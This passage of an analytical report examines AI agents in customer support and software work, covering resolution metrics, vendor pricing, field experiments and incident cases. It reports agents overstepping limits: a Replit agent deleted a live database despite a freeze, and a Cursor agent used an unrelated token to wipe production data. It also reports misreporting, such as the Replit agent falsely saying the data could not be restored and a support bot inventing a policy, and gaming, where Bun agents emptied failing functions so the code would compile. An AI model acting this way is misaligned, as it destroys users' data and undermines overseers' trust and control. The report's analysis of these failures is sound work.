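| Customer got an answer and left | 35 | 20 |
| Customer left before getting an answer | 10 | 0 |
| A person took over | 25 | 0 |

The resolution rate for the 100 customers is 30% if they have to confirm that their problem was solved, 65% if silence after an answer also counts, and 75% if every conversation without human staff counts. The agent actually solved 48 of the problems. Two customers confirmed a solution that didn't work, perhaps because they said thank you before noticing that the refund never arrived. The company could also leave out the ten customers who never got an answer and report 65 out of 90, or 72%.

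Satisfied and dissatisfied customers both often leave without saying anything, so the strict rate in this example is too low and the looser rates are too high. To find the true rate, someone would have to ask the 35 customers who left whether they were satisfied.

Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped or doesn't reply to it. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out the company's rules. Fin's reply to a greeting doesn't count as an answer. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Intercom doesn't count a resolution. If a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the resolution and the charge for it. As worded, this rule would not cancel the charge if the customer phoned instead.

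Other rules are more favorable to Intercom. It counts a resolution when a frustrated customer leaves quietly after an answer, and also when a customer asks for a person, is told to provide some details first, and gives up. The second case is hard to reconcile with the same rules' promise not to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a person.

### Ninety-nine cents

Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution. Stripe, the payments company that handles Intercom's billing, explains why Intercom rejected the usual price per employee using the software. A client with 1,000 support employees might eventually need only 200, so Intercom would earn less as Fin improved. A price per conversation would not have reflected what clients got from Fin either. Another case study, Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, describes a charge that applies only when a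 customer confirms that the answer worked, but Intercom's own rules contradict this. In the example above, the case study's description would mean 30 charges, or $29.70, while Intercom's rules would mean 65, or $64.35.

Schluntz and Zhang took such pricing as a sign of confidence, since a vendor that charges only for successes has to pay for its failures. But the model adds little to the cost of each failure. The ten-call support case priced earlier cost 5.3 cents on a mid-range model with caching. At that rate, 100 conversations would cost $5.30, and the charges for six successful ones would cover the model bill. A vendor with a poor agent could therefore still pay for the model, though it would have other costs too.

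A guarantee is stronger evidence. Intercom offers some large clients a guarantee of up to $1 million tied to a 65% resolution rate, according to CallSphere, a rival vendor.

Pricing per resolution also gives the vendor a reason to define "resolution" generously and to avoid escalation. Suppose the agent in the example starts trying one more answer before it offers a person, and five of the 25 customers who would have reached one give up. The resolution rate rises from 65% to 70% and the vendor earns another $4.95, although those five customers' problems remain unsolved. The client may not object, because its staff have five fewer cases to handle.

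There is no evidence that Intercom does this deliberately, and its clients can set their own escalation rules. Fin also escalates by default when it detects frustration, and Intercom doesn't charge for that. It does charge $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end with a handoff to a person, which makes planned escalations less costly for Intercom. But clients then pay for some "outcomes" that their staff still have to finish. Zendesk, a competitor, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

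The published resolution rates are vendors' figures. CallSphere reports that Intercom puts Fin's average at 67% across more than 7,000 clients and 40 million conversations, and says it improves by about 1% a month. Among those clients, the software company Lightspeed reports 72%, the trading firm Topstep 65% and the clothing rental service Nuuly 49%. All three use Fin, so much of the variation probably comes from what their customers ask. Nuuly also reports 95% customer satisfaction, so a low resolution rate doesn't necessarily mean bad service.

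### Feedback after the customer has gone

An agent that calls a refund tool gets immediate feedback on whether the refund went through, but it may never get feedback on whether the customer was satisfied. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 support chats from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. Customers rated only 17% of the chats. After 43% of the chats, the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days.

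People handled more than 98% of these chats, so the repeat contacts are weak evidence about AI. They do suggest that a conversation ending quietly is poor evidence that the problem was solved. Repeat contacts are also an imperfect measure, because some customers may return only to ask when their money will arrive, while others give up and never return.

Software can estimate a customer's mood sooner. Anthropic suggests comparing the mood at the start and end of each conversation, and aiming for it to stay the same or improve in 90% of conversations. But this measure would miss the mistake of the airline agent in the simulated tests that promised a refund against company policy, because the customer would have left happy.

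People can review the agent's work at three points:

- **Before a message goes out.** This protects the customer in that conversation, but it takes staff time for every message. Taobao's workers took an average of 15 seconds to reply and had about three chats open at once, which would leave little time to check a draft against the rules.
- **After an escalation.** By then, some of the damage may already have been done.
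- **After the conversation, by sampling.** This is cheaper, but nobody can recall a message the customer has already read, and the company may have to honour a promise in it.

A manager who reads a random sample of conversations will soon find common mistakes, such as the agent giving every customer the wrong deadline for returns, but rare ones are harder to find. If one conversation in 200 contains an improper refund, a manager who reads 100 random conversations has a 39% chance of seeing at least one.

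### When staff approve every message

Two large studies have examined AI assistants that draft replies for human staff. A person decides what to send, so these assistants aren't agents in the sense used here, but the studies show what review before sending can achieve.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers. They received an AI assistant in stages, so the study could compare workers who already had it with those who did not. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

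In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 34% for novices and low-skilled workers. They suggested that the assistant passes on the habits of the best workers, which would explain why it does little for people who already have those habits.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with an AI assistant for customer support staff at Taobao. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, and staff could use, edit or ignore its text. On average, staff with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings. But customers were about as likely as before to return with the same issue within three days, so the assistant apparently didn't help staff solve more problems.

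The fifth of workers with the highest earlier ratings did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers contacted support again. They spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the routines of workers used to handling several conversations at once.

Both studies found lower quality among the strongest workers, even though a person approved every message. The assistants in both studies date from 2023 or earlier, so better suggestions might remove this effect. But skilled workers can evidently do worse work with an assistant than they would alone, even when they have the final say.

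### When the agent talks to customers

Taobao also let an agent talk to customers directly. Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers to two groups. The 345 workers in the control group handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised an agent that took the standard problems, and continued to handle everything else. These problems made up only 5.8% of all chats.

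Each of the agent's chats had a human supervisor who could take over at any time. Monitoring software also escalated a chat if the problem seemed beyond the agent or the customer seemed frustrated.

Chats about standard problems became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether problems were solved, because the change in repeat contacts was not statistically significant. That conclusion seems slightly generous, since the increase was significant when they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day. In the daily analysis, they estimate that repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 5.2.

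Ratings for the supervisors' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched between conversations less often. This small gain offset the agent's lower ratings because there were 16 of these chats for every standard one. Across all chats, neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly.

A person took over 65% of the chats that the agent started. The table compares each group with similar chats that the control group handled. Wang and colleagues measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the results as percentages, which overstates large falls and understates large rises. The table gives the actual percentage changes.

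| What happened in the agent's chat | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3 points, uncertain | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

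Chats that the agent handled alone took about half as long as those handled by people, and customers were no more likely to contact support again. But customers rated these chats almost a point lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent's style of communication. A company that looked only at repeat contacts would therefore consider the chats a success despite their low ratings.

Workers were good at rescuing chats after technical failures. These chats took longer, but customers ended up about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start. Frustrated customers were much harder to win back. The software usually flagged them late in the chat, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suspect that workers saw these chats as lost causes. Pay may have contributed, because the usual quality bonus seems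 not to have applied to the standard chats.

The comparison probably makes these rescues look worse than they were. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the groups, but it didn't randomly assign customers to the rows of the table. Wang and colleagues matched the chats on 12 characteristics, which may not capture how angry a customer was at the start. Some customers who became frustrated with the agent might have been just as unhappy with a person. Results were better when supervisors chose to step in, but for the same reason, this doesn't prove that stepping in earlier caused the difference.

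Still, the experiment shows a weakness of relying on escalation in customer support. A worker who takes over a support chat gets a customer who has already spent several minutes with the agent and may be angry about it, whereas a programmer can discard a coding agent's failed attempt.

Alibaba built this agent in May 2024, and current models could probably handle more than 5.8% of its chats and finish more of them without human help. It is less clear whether customers would now rate these models as highly as human agents.

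### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of replacing support staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna's average resolution time was under two minutes, according to CX Dive. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski later told shareholders that the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. According to Finextra, the company had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 employees in a year through natural attrition, and Siemiatkowski hoped to reach 2,000.

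In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced that the company was hiring people for customer service again. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which workers logged in remotely, in what he called "an Uber-type of setup". He wanted customers always to have the option of a person. According to CX Today, he also admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality.

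This was only a partial retreat, though many people took it as proof that the AI had failed. The assistant still handled two-thirds of enquiries. Siemiatkowski hoped the new workers would eventually replace the few thousand whom Klarna employed through outside contractors, so the trial was partly a change in who did the human work. Klarna also reported that response times had improved by 82% since the assistant's launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%.

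By early 2026, Klarna estimated that its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees, up from 700, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. CX Today describes the current approach as "dual-track", with AI handling common questions and people handling cases that need more care. It recommends that companies quickly pass cases such as disputed charges, complaints and policy exceptions to people.

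Klarna's figures are all self-reported, and most measure volume or speed. The fall in repeat issues would be the best evidence that the assistant solves problems, but it is hard to judge without knowing how Klarna counted them. The company's experience suggests that an agent can handle most conversations for years while its owner remains dissatisfied with service quality. Klarna set a clear cost target but, by Siemiatkowski's account, gave too little attention to everything else.

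### How many jobs have gone

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports the results of a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders. Only 21% said their organisations had cut human support staff because of AI. These organisations cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months. If all the surveyed organisations were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of their combined staff.

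Most companies are reducing their staff less directly. In the survey, 45% had frozen hiring and 39% were moving support workers to other parts of the business. More than half had hired specialists to support their AI projects.

Seven per cent of all 275 leaders had also rehired people after earlier reductions, and another 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If the rehiring took place among the 21% that had made cuts because of AI, a third of that group has rehired. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that the recruitment firm Robert Half found nearly the same proportion among North American managers who had eliminated a role, in support or elsewhere, mainly because of AI. Their most common reason for rehiring was that AI needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. Robert Half makes money when companies hire, so it has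 an interest in this conclusion.

Staff numbers are only an indirect measure of how well agents work. A company may keep its staff because the agent performs poorly, because demand is growing, or because staff now handle the difficult cases. But staff numbers do show that high resolution rates haven't yet led most companies to close their support departments. If an agent resolves the shortest and easiest 67% of conversations, the remaining 33% can still account for most of the work. For instance, if a person needs three minutes for each easy case and 12 for each hard one, the agent has removed about a third of the work.

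### Asking for a person

Customers' views are hard to measure fairly because the companies that pay for surveys often sell support software. Parloa, which sells support agents, commissioned a survey of 1,001 American adults. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than half had tried to get around a chatbot. Only 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests, and 30.4% didn't trust it at all. For their greatest frustration, more people named a bot that didn't understand them than long waits.

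But 85% said they would be very or somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. That result suits a company that wants to replace other vendors' bots with its own. The standard is also demanding, and even Fin's 67% falls well short of it, despite including customers who left silently.

The ratings from Taobao are better evidence because they come from customers who had just used the service and Parloa had no part in collecting them. Ratings rose when staff sent messages that AI had helped to write, and fell when the agent ran the conversation. The two experiments used different systems and covered different problems, so they don't isolate the effect of having a person in the conversation, but they suggest that customers don't object to AI-written text as such.

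California's AB 1609 will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to help customers reach a person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). It must also disclose when a customer service representative is a chatbot. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) quotes a report that the business has one business day to schedule the conversation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says an earlier draft allowed only an hour.

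That draft let only public prosecutors enforce the law, with fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. For the final version, PYMNTS reports a maximum fine of $5,000 per violation, while GovBuddy (2026), a site that tracks legislation, reports $10,000.

Labour groups supported the bill, and a union, the Communications Workers of America, sponsored it. Business groups opposed it. CalChamber (2026), which represents Californian employers, argued in a letter that the requirements would raise costs, put stress on employees and make service worse, because staff need time for sensitive or complicated cases. This concern is reasonable if the deadline is strict, since a worker who has to answer the next request within 15 minutes may hurry the current customer. The option of an appointment should relieve some of that pressure, though a customer may then have to wait until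 the next day.

*EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) reported in July that new EU rules would soon give shoppers a similar right to request human help. The United States has no equivalent national law, and *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) criticises the federal government for leaving the matter to the states.

These laws strengthen human oversight because customers can escalate a case themselves, rather than relying on the agent to do it. A customer wrongly refused a refund can insist on a person. The right is less useful when the mistake favours the customer, who then has no reason to ask for a person, or when the customer doesn't know the rules. For example, someone who receives an improper refund is unlikely to report it, and someone who believes a false statement about the returns policy may keep the goods.

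## Cases in which the conditions held or were missing

### A bereavement fare and a login policy

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ruled on the claim of a customer who had believed a chatbot's false statement about a refund. On the day their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within a week, but didn't get the refund.

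Air Canada told the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The success criterion was clear, since the airline had published its policy. But no one checked the chatbot's answers against that policy before customers relied on them. One test question would probably have exposed the contradiction, so the missing check seems to explain the outcome. The airline eventually got feedback from Moffatt, who emailed a screenshot of the answer. Three days later, in February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem for correction.

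Moffatt had spoken to an employee much earlier, when he phoned the airline on the day of the chat and learned that each flight would cost about C$380 at the reduced rate. There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply, so the employee had no reason to notice the mistake. People also miss visible errors. The itemised costs in the tribunal's decision imply damages of C$670.88, but two addition errors reduced the award to C$650.88.

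The Air Canada case is well known, but it is limited evidence about AI agents. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it was using in November 2022, and it may well have given prewritten answers. The chatbot also only gave information, so it was not an agent in the sense used here.

The same is true of the support bot for the code editor Cursor. In April 2025, customers were being logged out when they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how they asked for help and got an email from "Sam", a bot, which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy that did not exist. According to eWeek, the email described one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Michael Truell, a cofounder, corrected the statement on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug, but some customers had reportedly cancelled by then.

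This error would have been harder to catch than the one at Air Canada. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a written rule, whereas the Cursor bot made up a rule on a subject where the company had none. A checker that looked only for contradictions might have passed the email. To catch the error, it would have needed to reject any policy it couldn't find in the company's documents.

The bot also should have passed the reports to an engineer, since nobody had yet explained the logouts. Instead, it presented a fault as a policy, which gave customers a reason to stop reporting it and could have delayed the repair. Signing the emails with a human name made this worse, because customers who think they have reached a person are less likely to ask for one.

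### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, where users describe software and an agent writes it. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent ran commands that deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

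The agent ran the commands after seeing empty results from the database. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself, Fortune (2025) reported. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

Lemkin was present, had stated his wishes clearly and was talking to the agent throughout. But he had no way to enforce the freeze, and development and live use shared one database. The shared database explains the damage but not why the agent ignored the freeze. With separate databases, the same commands would have erased only test data. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. It also announced a planning-only mode, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a true freeze.

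A more capable model made a similar mistake in April 2026. Crane describes the incident at his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The request deleted the live database, and the backups seemed to disappear with it.

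The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct bookings from payments and emails.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tokens with narrower permissions existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's request was sent directly by software and took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to such requests.

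Railway also recovered all the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident record, still lists "significant data loss", which was a fair description when Crane wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion. Anyone who counts harms from such records could easily mistake an early report for the final result.

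Both agents wrote apologetic explanations when their users asked what had happened. The reply that Crane treats as a confession is better evidence of which instructions his agent had than of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. One of the rules the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a tool that records changes to code, unless the user asked for them. That rule didn't mention databases. The agent should still have inferred that deleting one was off limits, but a token that can't delete anything is a much better safeguard than a written rule.

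The deletion that fits the 2024 rule worst happened to Alexey Grigorev, an expert who teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers and databases. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reported in March that Grigorev had been using Claude Code to update a new website. He wanted the site to share some infrastructure with his existing teaching platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

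Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes what happened. Terraform keeps a file listing everything it manages, and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform on the new computer began to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six. Grigorev had switched off the agent's permission requests, but he noticed the problem and stopped it. He told the agent to delete only the new resources, leave the live system alone and show him a list first.

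While the agent was deleting them, Grigorev brought over the old file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. Terraform's list now described the live system. The agent then suggested deleting everything with one command instead of piece by piece. He agreed, not knowing that the list had changed, and the command destroyed his database and the backups attached to it. Amazon, which hosted them, had kept a hidden copy and took 24 hours to make it available.

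This job had conversation, a clear instruction, and a reviewer who knew the tool and had the power to refuse. His oversight wasn't meaningful, since he lacked the one fact that mattered. But if every failed review counts as not meaningful, no case could count against the condition that oversight be meaningful. It would be more useful to require that the reviewer see what a command will affect. An up-to-date list of the resources to be deleted would probably have saved the database.

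Grigorev blames his process rather than the agent. He has added deletion protection and a nightly backup that doesn't depend on the database. He considers blocking individual commands inadequate, and cites a post about an agent that couldn't use a deletion command, so it wrote a Python script to do the same thing. For serious work, he recommends giving agents no access to live systems.

### Moving Bun to another language

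Agents also ran destructive commands during a successful 2026 project, but this had little effect on the outcome. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig. Bun had memory errors, many of which the compiler for another language, Rust, would reject. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he had agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust between May 3 and May 14.

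About two minutes into the full run, agents began disrupting one another's work by using git commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner stopped them, banned the commands and resumed the run. The agents were working on a separate copy of the code, so Bun's users noticed nothing.

At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. They followed a fixed cycle in which one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults, and another corrected them, so this was a workflow with agents inside it. The work passed through several checks.

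| Check | What it tested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Whether the code obeyed the language's rules | About 16,000 errors at first |
| Two AI reviewers | Whether a change had faults, judged without seeing the writer's reasoning | Caught memory errors in code that had compiled |
| Test suite | Whether Bun behaved as before, in about 60,000 tests on Linux with nearly 1.4 million individual checks | Failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and later to none |
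| Sumner | Whether the other checks were working | Confirmed that the tests had really run and compared much of the old and new code himself |

The test suite was written in TypeScript, a third language, so it worked for both versions. It gave the agents an unusually complete success criterion, which was that the new program should behave like the old one. Even so, agents could meet an intermediate goal in the wrong way. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

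People made the decisions that could not be left to the tests. Sumner chose to translate everything at once and to keep the original structure so that his team could still maintain the code. He spent about three hours discussing translation rules with the model and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions rather than repairing the code by hand. He also decided when to merge the new version and kept it out of numbered releases until he had more confidence in it.

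All tests passed on six platforms, with none removed or skipped, but the new version had 19 known faults that the old one did not have. In one, an agent had copied a necessary operation into a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of finished releases, so the operation did not run in them. In another, a temporary number lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A comment beside the number described it as a stand-in, but the reviewers did not catch it.

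Sumner's team has fixed all 19. The team also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one, though some of those fixes were made after the translation. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and supplied the model, so it had an interest in publicising a success. But Claude Code has run on the new version since June. Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic was willing to rely on the code.

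Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that such estimates are often too low because colleagues keep adding features to the old version during the rewrite. A rewrite planned for nine months can take two years. This project largely avoided that problem because it took only 11 days.

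The conditions clearly contributed to this result, since the agents could not have removed the failures in 972 files without tests to reveal them. But the tests came from years of earlier work and described a program that already existed. A team building a new product has no old version to copy, so the case is weaker evidence about new features than about translation.

### A byte-for-byte match

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have an even stricter check. A game cartridge contains machine code, which people can barely read. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes "matching decompilation", in which someone writes source code in C that must compile to machine code identical to the original, byte for byte.

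One developer used Claude Code to decompile 51% of *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. An earlier system built on language models had matched 74% of the functions in a benchmark. GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* reports a test on 60 functions from two other game projects.

A wrong function has almost no chance of passing this check, because identical machine code behaves identically, so *d* in the delegation formula is close to one. The unfinished 49% is disappointing but not dangerous, since everyone can see which parts don't match yet. The check also rejects some correct code that compiles differently, but this does little harm because the agent can see the mismatch and try again.

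The comparison still leaves part of the job to people. Variable names generally don't appear in the machine code, so source code with meaningless names can match perfectly and still be nearly useless to a reader. Someone has to work out what each part of the game does and judge whether the names explain it. The author also chose the game and had spent a year studying the problem and building tools.

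Some hobbyists also care whether AI wrote the code. Read Only Memo (2026) welcomed RecompOne, a related project for PlayStation games, partly because its developers promise that AI wrote none of it, though comparing bytes can't verify that promise.

### How these cases became known

Failures in customer support are likely to be overrepresented among famous cases because the customer sees them first. Moffatt sued, and Cursor's customers posted on Reddit. The deleted databases became known because the damage had already got past any review and reached a live system, and Lemkin and Crane published their own accounts. A bad change that a maintainer rejects may leave only a comment on a pull request.

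Some customer support failures go almost unnoticed. If Air Canada's chatbot had promised Moffatt too little instead of too much, he might have paid the full fare without ever learning of the discount. Klarna's quality problems became widely known only because its chief executive talked about them.

The cases cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the projects that gave agents access to live data. Three deleted databases would be alarming among a thousand such projects, but not among ten million. The cases also cannot show how often agents succeed, since few people would have heard of the Bun translation if Sumner had abandoned it after a week.

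A missing condition is also easy to find after a failure. Lemkin's app used the same shared database on the days when nothing went wrong, and other users presumably worked that way without losing anything. Cases are more useful for identifying which changes would have limited the damage. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin, and a narrower token or a delay on deletion would have protected Crane. None of these changes would have required a better model or a more attentive reviewer.
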